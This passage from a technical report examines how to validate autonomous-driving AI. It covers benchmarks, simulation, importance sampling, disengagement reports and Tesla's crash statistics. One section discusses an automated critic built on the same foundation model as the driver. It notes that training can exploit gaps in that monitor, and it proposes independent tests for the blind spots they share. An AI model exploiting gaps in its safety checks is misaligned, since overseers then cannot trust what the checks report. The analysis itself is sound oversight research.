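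For graininess, the limit was the greatest strength at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its normal value. Over all the clips, this limit was 50. For junctions and stop signals it was 70, the highest strength tested, probably because traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out even in a poor image. It was 50 for keeping in lane and following another vehicle, and only 30 for moving slightly to the right within a lane, though the study had just seven clips of that manoeuvre. The uncertainty ranges are wide, running from 10 to 70 for lane keeping.

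The model's written explanation changed in 34% of the altered clips. When it did, the planned path changed about five times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. The size of the path change did not depend on how much of the wording changed.

This can be consistent with the finding from Wagner's team that the path hardly depends on the reasoning, if poor images disturb the explanation and the path separately. A changed explanation could then be a useful warning sign without causing the path to change.

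Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the path changes that accompanied a new explanation into six bands and treated the top two as severe. The table's last column combines their figures to give the share of all altered clips that had both a new explanation and a severe path change.

| Manoeuvre | Graininess tolerated | Clips with a new explanation | Severe share of those | Severe share of all altered clips |
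|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Performance at stop signals and intersections seems robust when judged by average error, but the most severe failures happen there. A poor image that shifts a car slightly in its lane usually causes a small error, while one that turns a decision to stop into a decision to go changes the whole path.

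The researchers say that failures at intersections are rare, but the table gives reason for doubt, since explanations changed more often at intersections than in lane keeping. "Severe" refers only to how far the path moved, and nobody checked whether the new path would have caused a collision.

A safety engineer needs more than a single limit on image quality. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose that developers specify the ODD by stating, for each manoeuvre, how much disturbance it tolerates and the share of severe failures. This is useful for hazards that developers have already identified, such as fog, but it doesn't test how the model responds to an unfamiliar event when the camera image is clear.

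### How far benchmark results can support the claim

Benchmark designers choose most scenes for looking odd, which can make models seem better than they are. People photograph odd scenes and post them online, and the photographs become training data for foundation models. Burning cars are probably well represented in that data. A person holding a loose stop sign is less striking, and the caption on a photograph of the scene might omit the detail that matters. A model could therefore do well on striking scenes but poorly in rare situations that look ordinary.

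Automatic selection has a similar bias. Waymo's rules work only if its perception software labelled the scene correctly, and Waymo used Gemini to search for some unusual objects. Scenes that both failed to detect would be missing from the dataset, though they might be among the most useful tests.

It is also hard to show that a test scene is new to a foundation model. NVIDIA used separate regions for training and testing, so the two sets share no streets, but this doesn't show what the underlying language model had learned from other sources. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took their clips from a public NVIDIA dataset, and some clips may resemble or overlap with the driving data that NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo. KITScenes LongTail has been public since March, so developers of later models could have trained on it, deliberately or not.

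Some overlap between training data and test scenes is harmless to passengers, who benefit even if a model handles burning cars because it has seen thousands of pictures of them. But its success is then weak evidence of how it would handle something new. To measure that, an independent group could record whole types of event after the model's training ended, keep them private, and use them in only one test.

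Most of these scores are also open-loop, meaning that the scene doesn't respond to the car. Small steering errors can't grow, and other drivers don't react to what the car does. The multi-maneuver score has a correlation of 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation in that score. Xu and colleagues point out that even software that ignores the cameras and extends the car's past motion can score well on nuScenes.

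Open-loop scores can be misleading. In one experiment, NVIDIA researchers compared two ways for *Alpamayo-R1* to produce its path. The better one reduced the open-loop error by only about 5%, but in the AlpaSim simulator it more than doubled the distance between at-fault events, from 0.59 to 1.27 km. Closed-loop tests are more informative if the simulator is realistic enough.

A public benchmark can do little to test the claim that foundation models leave fewer unknown hazardous scenarios. Someone had to recognize each scene as interesting before adding it, and any developer who downloads the dataset then knows about it too. Benchmarks can still reveal failures in scenes that everyone thought were easy. Publishing the result for every scene, not just averages, would also show where a new model fails and an older one succeeded.

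Verifying the claim about residual risk requires far more scenes. A model that passed all 75 of NVIDIA's simulated scenarios could still fail in up to 4% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The limit would be about 0.75% for a model that passed all 400 test scenes in KITScenes LongTail and 0.2% for one that passed all 1,505 of Waymo's, but no model in these studies comes close to a perfect record.

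The same calculation used for unfamiliar situations gives a stricter test for deaths. If a car meets one difficult situation every 3,100 miles, as Waymo's figures suggest, and all its fatal crashes happen in those situations, it would have to get through about 89,000 of them without a death to show that it matches the American death rate. The situations would have to be drawn from the road in their natural proportions.

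## Simulated rare events and whether they can be trusted

A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles to meet 89,000 difficult situations, but a simulator can produce them one after another. It can also simulate situations that no company would stage on a public road, such as a child running out between parked vehicles, and engineers can repeat each one with every new version of the software. Simulation is therefore the most obvious way to avoid driving such long distances. Whether it works depends on how closely the simulated events match real ones and how accurately the frequency of the real ones is known.

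### How closed-loop simulation works

In a closed-loop simulation, what the car does changes what happens next. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. A simulator can work through such a scene in short steps, each covering perhaps a tenth of a second:

1. The simulator works out what the car's cameras, radar and lidar would detect at that moment. Some simulators skip this and give the driving software a list of objects.
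2. The driving software plans a path, as it would on the road.
3. A model of the vehicle calculates how far the car moves, turns and slows.
4. Models of the other road users choose their next movements in response.
5. The simulator updates every position, checks for collisions and starts the next step.

If the car brakes hard on the road, the driver behind may brake too, or may react too late. In a replayed recording, that driver keeps to the recorded speed and can hit the car if it brakes where it didn't in the recording. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these "ghost" collisions and reports that driving models had significantly fewer of them in a simulator with responsive traffic. A replay can also hide a danger. If a cyclist swerved out of the way in the recording, they will swerve in the replay too, even if the new software leaves less time to react.

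### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates what the car's cameras and lidar would record. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including in response to the car's actions. Waymo built this one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators learn only from what their developers' vehicles have recorded, so they have little basis for generating events missing from those recordings, such as tornadoes.

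Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can change the car's path, for instance to see whether it could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the scene by moving road users or altering the road layout and traffic signals. They can also describe what they want in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a drive out of a raging fire. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar, so a driver's recording of a burning car could become a test for Waymo's software.

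The World Model is therefore a promising tool for finding failures. If the car drives straight at a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate why, even though a car in Phoenix is unlikely to meet one. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated sensor data match real data, or for how often the car behaves the same way in simulation as on the road.

The simulated lidar data are the hardest to check. Waymo trained the World Model further to convert what Genie 3 learned from video into lidar readings. Engineers can compare simulated readings of ordinary cars with many real ones, but they probably have very few real readings of burning cars, unless they have set some alight on a test track. Smoke can reflect laser pulses, so an error in simulating it could change whether the car treats it as an obstacle.

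Waymo says that its software has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. That is more than the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to demonstrate a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. But a simulated mile can replace a road mile in that calculation only if dangerous events are as frequent in the simulator as on the road and turn out the same way.

### Simulating dangerous events more often

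Events don't have to be equally frequent if the developer corrects for the difference. Importance sampling is a statistical method for doing this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n simulated drives,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. If the simulator makes a situation a thousand times more common than it is on the road, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

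Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one drive in 100,000, and the automated car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one crash per five million drives. The table compares an ordinary simulation with one in which half the drives include a dangerous cut-in.

| | Natural frequency | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drives | 500 million | 10,000 |
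| Drives with a dangerous cut-in | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100 / 500 million = 1 in 5 million | 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 5 million |

The two simulations estimate the crash rate with about the same precision, but the accelerated one needs 50,000 times fewer drives because it leaves out nearly all the uneventful ones.

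Real traffic is harder because many vehicles move at once and danger can develop in countless ways. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) showed that the method can still work. The team built a traffic simulation from recordings of human driving. A neural network then learned when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, while the others kept driving naturally. Most moments of driving are uneventful and teach such a network nothing, so the team trained it only on the critical ones, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

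On a simulated two-lane highway, the natural simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the accelerated one needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated tests, but the number of tests fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the total. Based on the paper's figures, the accelerated simulation needed about 290 crashes to reach this precision, compared with about 30 in the natural one.

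The team also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two empty test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching the same precision with natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track.

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that they equal, on average, those from the natural simulation. This validates the speed-up but doesn't show that the simulation matches real roads. For that, the team relies on having built the natural simulation from real driving data. The simulation covered only moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and the team left weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and other conditions for later research.

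### Events the simulator leaves out

The formula gives the right answer only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that could end in a crash. Suppose the car in the earlier example, which crashes once in five million drives because of cut-ins, also meets a burning vehicle once in a million drives and crashes in half of those cases. That adds a crash every two million drives. If the simulator never generates a fire, running it for longer will only give a more precise estimate of one crash in five million drives, when the true rate is three and a half times as high.

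Adding fires to the simulator solves only part of the problem, because the weight of each crash also depends on p(x), how often fires occur on the road. If the developer's figure for p(x) is ten times too low, the estimated risk from fires will also be ten times too low. The World Model can generate rare events, such as an encounter with an elephant, but generating them doesn't provide an estimate of how often they occur on American roads.

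When a developer doesn't know how often an event happens, it can sometimes assume a frequency that is certainly too high. For example, if driving records show that an event happens at most once in ten million miles, using that figure gives a cautious estimate of the risk. This doesn't work for events that nobody has thought of simulating.

### A larger test in Michigan

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Nature paper, applied accelerated testing to a newer version of Autoware. They simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. From about 3,500 runs of a route around the track, they estimated that the software would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average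 human driver.

The test also revealed failures the team had not been looking for. In one, Autoware planned a new path after another vehicle edged into a roundabout, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another, the car stopped partway through a left turn because the software predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going. The testers had not known about this limitation, but the software's manual already listed it.

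The roundabout fault is good evidence that simulation can find hazards in Area 3. However, the team gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of simulated sensor data. Software tested this way can't misread a fire, because it never has to recognize one. The shortcut also doesn't work for a pure end-to-end model, which takes in only sensor data. Liu's team suggests adding sensor simulation for such models.

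A second limitation, particularly relevant to foundation models, is that a short test could easily miss dangerous mistakes that a model might make in situations any person would find easy. According to the method paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment…, Part I* (2026), the simulator selects which moments to make more dangerous by estimating how likely a crash would be if a human-like driver were in the car's place. It therefore concentrates on situations that are hard for people and produces easy ones no more often than they naturally occur. If the model did make a mistake in an easy situation during the test, the weighting would still count it correctly.

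### Comparing simulated and real outcomes

A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides real failures and creates false confidence. Errors in a simulator can also make the car fail where it otherwise wouldn't, so engineers waste time on faults that don't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Nearly all of them include some validation, but only 61 report more than one of these kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

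Safety outcomes matter most, and good results on the other measures don't guarantee them. A simulated image may look almost identical to a photograph but differ in the detail that makes the car brake. Lambertenghi's team warns that including real-world content in a simulation does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same conclusion.

Some simulators can't produce the crashes they are supposed to measure. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same driving model in two simulators, with five million short drives in each. The model had no crashes in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that is free of accidents by design, and 276 in a simulator with more natural traffic. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a trial with the default settings of a common car-following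 model also produced no contacts, because the simulated drivers kept such large gaps. A long record without a simulated crash may therefore reflect the traffic model more than how safely the car drives.

Liu's team avoided this by giving each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. With simulated human drivers in every car, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the team had adjusted the chances of different human errors until the simulated crashes matched real statistics, so the match shows only that the adjustment worked. A better test would be to adjust the simulator with data from one city and then predict the crashes in another. Even that test would show only that the simulator reproduces human mistakes, and an automated car may crash for different reasons.

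The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same driving software on a real road and in a simulated copy of it. *Cam2Sim* (2026) did this for one scenario. The software completed all three runs on the real road but failed all three in a standard simulator, so the simulated failures were false alarms. When the researchers replaced the simulator's images with ones reconstructed from real camera footage, the software again completed all three runs. This is encouraging for reconstructed images, but with only three runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence).

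Simulated results can also correlate closely with real ones without matching them. In *DREAM* (2026), a study of robot arms, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was at least 0.98, and the simulation ranked three types of control software correctly. Yet simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. A simulator like this is very useful for choosing between two versions of the software but much less useful for showing that one of them meets an acceptance criterion, because an error of a few percentage points is enormous compared with a rate of one crash in several hundred thousand miles.

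Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how developers can correct for such errors with paired tests. They measure the same scenarios on the road and in simulation, calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of results, and then add a large number of purely simulated runs. The number of road tests needed for a given precision falls to about

1 − ρ²

of the original number. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 75%. The simulator doesn't have to give the right absolute figures, because the paired tests reveal by how much it is off.

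This works well for things that can be measured on every drive, such as how close the car comes to other vehicles, but it is hard to use for crashes. If none of the paired road drives ended in a crash, the road result is the same every time, so there is no correlation to calculate. Luo's team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, say measuring such extreme outcomes is also critical but not the focus of their work.

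Good agreement on ordinary driving doesn't show that a simulator is right about rare situations. Suppose a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic perfectly but gets every unfamiliar situation wrong, and the car meets one every 10,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, the simulator would be wrong in about ten situations and right for at least 99.9% of the distance, but all its errors would occur where the car depends on generalization. An overall score can hide this sort of disagreement. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared two driving benchmarks and found that the overall score on one had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on the other, while the first benchmark's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with that driving score.

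Researchers can instead validate a simulator on the rare events themselves. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones, including how quickly drivers reacted, how hard they braked and what kinds of collision followed. It reports that its generated crashes match real ones more closely overall than those of competing methods. This is the right kind of evidence for the types of crash in the records, but it can't validate simulations of events with no records. Waymo hopes Genie 3's broad knowledge will help most with those events.

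### Implausible dangers

Generative models can easily create dangerous scenes, but those scenes may not be realistic. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) survey models that compress a scene into an internal representation and predict how it will develop. Such a model can be steered towards danger to generate rare events, but Zeng and Dong warn that this can produce scenes that are physically impossible or in which people behave unrealistically. For example, simulated pedestrians who run at the car from every direction will cause many crashes, but avoiding those crashes may do little for safety on real roads.

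Steering can also make the model generate the same few dangerous situations repeatedly. A million generated scenes might then contain only a handful of distinct hazards, so the scene count would make the test look more thorough than it is. The coverage metrics that engineers use for recorded scenarios work only if their categories separate one hazard from another. According to Zeng and Dong, the field still lacks standard ways to measure how much of the long tail the generated scenes cover, how realistic they are, and whether using them makes cars safer.

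Each prediction in a long simulation builds on the previous one, so small errors accumulate until objects disappear or vehicles move in impossible ways. A scene can also look sharp but be wrong about what matters for driving, for example by showing a driver yield when a real one would not. To simulate a burning car, the simulator would have to get right how the flames look and spread, how other drivers react and whether someone runs into the road.

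### One foundation model in three roles

Waymo's automated critic reviews driving in simulation and on the road. It checks for unsafe or illegal driving and for smaller faults, such as uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that the driver, the simulator and the critic are "all fueled by the same underlying AI". Improving the shared foundation model can therefore benefit all three, but a gap in what it has learned could also affect them all.

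Suppose the model has not learned that a person holding a stop sign is directing traffic. The simulator might generate people who hold stop signs while waiting to cross. The driver would go ahead without hurting anyone, and the critic would approve. Every simulated test would then make this behavior look safe, even though it could injure someone on a real road.

In an example with invented numbers, the driver mishandles one unfamiliar scene in 1,000. If the critic independently misses 5% of those mistakes, one unfamiliar scene in 20,000 contains an undetected mistake. If the two tend to fail on the same scenes and the critic misses half of the driver's mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000, ten times as high. Engineers could still measure a 5% miss rate if they tested the critic on other kinds of mistakes.

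Training could also create shared blind spots. In what Waymo calls its inner learning loop, which the simulator and critic power, the driver is trained in simulation with rewards or penalties for its actions. This training tends to remove the mistakes that the critic detects and leave the ones it doesn't. Zeng and Dong describe the general risk that a model will exploit the gaps in an incomplete measure of safety.

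Waymo recognizes the danger and writes that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Its main safeguard is real driving. It combines the critic with what it calls calibrated driving data, and the critic also reviews drives on public roads, where the foundation model doesn't control what other people do. If the car misunderstands a person with a loose sign on a real road, the person may shout, jump back or call the police. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace this experience. Real driving is a strong safeguard against mistakes that happen fairly often, but a weaker one against mistakes so rare that the fleet hasn't made them yet.

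Waymo also says that the critic frees its engineers to work on the most complex cases. Human reviewers can catch a blind spot that all three models share if they see the relevant drives. But if the critic selects the drives for review, people will mostly not see the problems it misses. A random sample of drives would avoid this bias, though it would contain few rare events.

Another safeguard is that the foundation model represents objects and roads explicitly as well as in learned numbers. Waymo says this makes physically correct simulation possible and gives the critic feedback that engineers can verify. A program can calculate whether two vehicles overlap without using learned judgement, so a shared blind spot is unlikely to hide a simulated collision. The blind spot could still hide a misunderstanding, for example of a hand signal, because measuring distances doesn't show what the signal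 means. The separate onboard check of each path has much the same limitation.

The critic may well still detect things the driver missed, because Waymo adapts the foundation model separately for each role and a critic that reviews a finished drive can take into account what happened next. The models' common origin therefore doesn't prove that they share blind spots, but it is a reason to test for them.

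An independent group could run such a test by collecting real mistakes made by Waymo's driver and by an unrelated company's system. It would have to find them without the critic's help, for example from random drives and reports by passengers or police officers. Waymo's critic and one built on an unrelated model would then review both sets. If Waymo's driver made subtler mistakes than the other system, both critics would miss more of them. If only Waymo's critic missed markedly more of the Waymo driver's mistakes, that would be strong evidence that the two share a blind spot.

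The test would be practical because the mistakes don't have to be crashes. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 15% miss rate from a 5% one, the group would need about 140 mistakes in each set, or a little over 200 once it includes the second critic's results. Waymo's descriptions of the critic don't give a miss rate.

The simulator needs to be tested separately from the driving software. Waymo could freeze a version of the simulator, wait for its cars to encounter kinds of events that were absent from the simulator's training data, and give the simulator only the opening moments of each event. An independent group could then check whether the real outcome was among those the simulator had rated as likely. If the simulator did well on most events but poorly on those the driving software mishandled, the two would probably share a weakness.

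## Disengagement counts and miles driven under supervision

Engineers need to check simulators against real driving, which for most developers still means driving with a person ready to take over. A disengagement occurs when that person takes over or the system hands control back. For more than a decade, California required companies to report disengagements, and the counts became the best-known public measure of progress in self-driving.

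### California's annual reports

In 2012, California passed a law permitting road tests of automated vehicles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote testing rules that took effect in September 2014, as Automotive Fleet reported at the time.

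Each company had to report its test miles and disengagements once a year. A disengagement counted under *Section 227.50* of the California Code of Regulations if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), had a row for each disengagement, where companies entered the type of road, the cause, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

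In its last annual announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV warned against using disengagement reports to rank companies, describing the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Such a ranking is easy to make because dividing miles by disengagements gives one number per company. Waymo's figure for 2017 was 5,596 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report, so a company with one every ten miles would have looked more than 500 times worse.

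### What has replaced them

The DMV abolished the disengagement report when it adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the new collision reports began on April 28 and monthly reports began on August 26. The first quarterly reports, for vehicles in commercial service, were due by September 30.

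| New report | What a company has to report |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking in tests | The system cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph |
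| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode |
| Collisions | The same crash reports that federal rules require |
| Notices of noncompliance | From July 2026, alleged traffic violations that police officers observe |

These reports should be easier to compare, but they may leave out the events that matter most for judging safety in rare situations. Suppose a test car heads straight past a burning vehicle and the driver grabs the wheel. The old definition counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover. The new definition counts it only if the software malfunctioned or its performance degraded, and the system may have worked as designed. The rule is clearer about malfunctions than about what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies, so companies might differ on whether to report the event as degraded performance.

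The hard-braking reports will include some scenes that the system misread, but not those where the car should have braked and didn't. Companies have to state what kind of object the system braked for, and the California DMV's list of examples includes "no recognized object".

### Why the rate misleads

Companies had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one. Some engineers also disengaged their systems on purpose to test them. The DMV now describes its old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the text of the regulation mentioned only failures and takeovers required for safety.

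The reports also left out driving in other states and driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. According to the Assembly's overview, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It didn't have to report disengagements for the miles it drove under that permit.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies test identical software that makes a dangerous error once every 5,000 miles in the city and once every 50,000 miles on freeways. Company A tests only in the city and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which adds three precautionary takeovers for every necessary one. Company B drives mostly on freeways and reports only the takeovers that prevented a crash.

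| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Freeway miles | 0 | 200,000 |
| Dangerous errors | 60 | 24 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 180 | 0 |
| Disengagements reported | 240 | 24 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,250 | 12,500 |

Company B looks ten times better even though its software is the same. The choice of roads accounts for a factor of 2.5, and how precautionary takeovers are counted accounts for a factor of four.

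If a company would lose investors or customers over a low ranking, it has a reason to tell its test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Waiting improves the published figure but makes the testing more dangerous. An inattentive driver also improves the figure, because a harmless mistake that nobody notices isn't counted.

The rate also gives every event the same weight, so in a ranking, a system shutdown followed by a crash counts no more than a driver taking over to get around a delivery van. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, according to the Assembly's overview.

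### What disengagements can still show

A developer can learn from its own trend if it keeps the routes, the drivers' instructions and the counting rule the same, and if it records enough disengagements. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose by 9%, from 5,128 in 2016 to 5,596 in 2017. But the 2017 figure is based on only 63 disengagements, and chance could easily change a count that small by a quarter in either direction.

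The individual events are more useful than the rate. Waymo attributed 19 of the 63 disengagements to unwanted manoeuvres, 16 to perception errors and one to a reckless road user. To find out how serious an event was, engineers can load the recording into a closed-loop simulator, remove the takeover and let the software continue. If the simulated car hits something, the driver probably prevented a crash. If the cause is also missing from the developer's catalogue, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, which is the purpose of searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can also use a log of these causes to make a Good–Turing estimate of how often the fleet will meet new ones.

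A simulated replay of a takeover is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how other people would have reacted. That may be why California now requires companies to report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened. Replaying takeovers also can't uncover mistakes the test driver missed.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. This makes it a driver-assistance system. California's disengagement reports covered only more automated systems, so they never included takeovers by Tesla owners.

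Tesla publishes miles per major collision instead. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles with FSD engaged, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives Tesla's comparison figures.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) engaged | 5.3 million |
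| Manual driving in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Manual driving in a Tesla without them | 860,000 |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,000 |

In July, the first figure was 5.5 million and the second 2.2 million, according to EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories.

FSD's February figure is eight times the American average. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features already do 3.3 times better than average, so FSD can account for a factor of 2.4 at most. Tesla has compared FSD with both baselines. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) quotes a claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Elluswamy claimed in July that FSD is twice as safe as manual driving, according to BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*.

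Tesla generally counts a collision as major when an airbag or a similar single-use device deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. For the national average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that many of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, so the human record includes milder crashes than the FSD record. The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new car has.

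Tesla acknowledges that its national estimate may be too high or too low. It regards the comparison within its own fleet as the most valid, because the same equipment records both kinds of driving. Tesla also breaks the results down by road type, and EVwire reports reductions in major collisions of about 45% on highways, 69% on arterial roads and 40% on local streets. These figures partly address the objection that people use FSD mainly on easy roads, but they can't correct for people using it in easier conditions on the same road. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare. This would leave some of the hardest driving to the human, and any resulting crash would count as manual driving.

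The five-second limit could have a similar effect. If an owner takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Federal rules require a report if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. By a rough estimate from the published counts, about 1,060 of the 16,131 major collisions in manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have to be reassigned to FSD to erase its advantage. That is more than the 830 Tesla now attributes to FSD, so the shorter limit alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

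Critics have turned to the federal crash reports because Tesla doesn't control the reporting rule. Motorhead, a newsletter by Brad Munchen, counted Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. Crashes off the highway rose 186% from a year earlier, to 414, and highway crashes rose 160%, to 536. Munchen says crashes grew faster than miles driven. The share of FSD miles driven in cities also grew, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, but that change would raise the overall collision rate by only about 7%, based on Tesla's baseline, in which collisions are about three times as frequent off the highway.

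This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure FSD's crash rate. The federal reports combine crashes involving FSD with those involving Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, so dividing the total by FSD miles gives the wrong rate. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Tesla also redacts the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved conditions. Without those fields, outsiders can't tell which crashes involved rare situations or whether newer software handles them better.

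### Why a shared record does not measure the machine

Even a perfect crash count would describe the car and its owner together. Suppose every major collision with FSD engaged begins with a dangerous error by the software that the owner fails to correct. This is a simplification, since other drivers cause some crashes. Then

collisions per mile = errors per mile × share of errors the owner misses

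Tesla's safety figures include the left side, one collision per 5.3 million miles, but neither factor on the right. Very different values of those factors could produce the same rate.

| Dangerous errors that owners correct | Miles per major collision without the owner |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.65 million |
| 87.5% | About 660,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,300 |

If owners correct more than seven of every eight errors, the software alone would do worse than Tesla's estimate of the American average. If they correct 99%, it would do about 12 times worse than that average. The record is still good evidence about supervised FSD, which is what Tesla sells today.

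The share of errors that owners miss also changes over time. Somebody who has to step in every ten miles watches for trouble. After a year without a problem, the same person has little reason to keep watching, and people are generally poor at looking out for something that almost never happens. If the software's errors fall from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000 while the share that owners miss rises from 1% to 10%, the published collision rate stays at one per million miles, even though the software is ten times better. If owners paid even less attention, the rate would rise.

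Tesla has some evidence that owners pay attention. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of its safety studies, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. The driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. The strength of this evidence depends on how strict the monitoring is, and Koopman considers it permissive enough to keep FSD engaged when drivers are inattentive. Drivers can also look at the road without being ready to act.

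### The dispute over the route to driverless cars

Tesla argues for supervised driving on the grounds that only an enormous fleet encounters enough rare situations to learn from. According to Electrek, Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles, having earlier suggested 6 billion. Tesla owners passed 10 billion in the spring, when they were adding about 29 million miles a day. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars for the following year.

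The argument has force because Tesla owners had driven about 12 billion miles by July. In the earlier long-list example, where each type of hazard occurs once per billion miles, that distance is enough to encounter each type 12 times on average and miss almost none.

But a fleet discovers a hazard only if someone or something notices it. If the car drives past a burning vehicle without incident and the owner does nothing, there may be no reason to save the recording. If the fleet flags one encounter in ten, about 30% of the hazard types remain undiscovered after 12 billion miles. If it flags one in a hundred, about 89% do. Tesla would also have to fix what it finds and show that the fixes work. No number of supervised miles, including Musk's threshold, shows by itself that the cars are safe without supervision.

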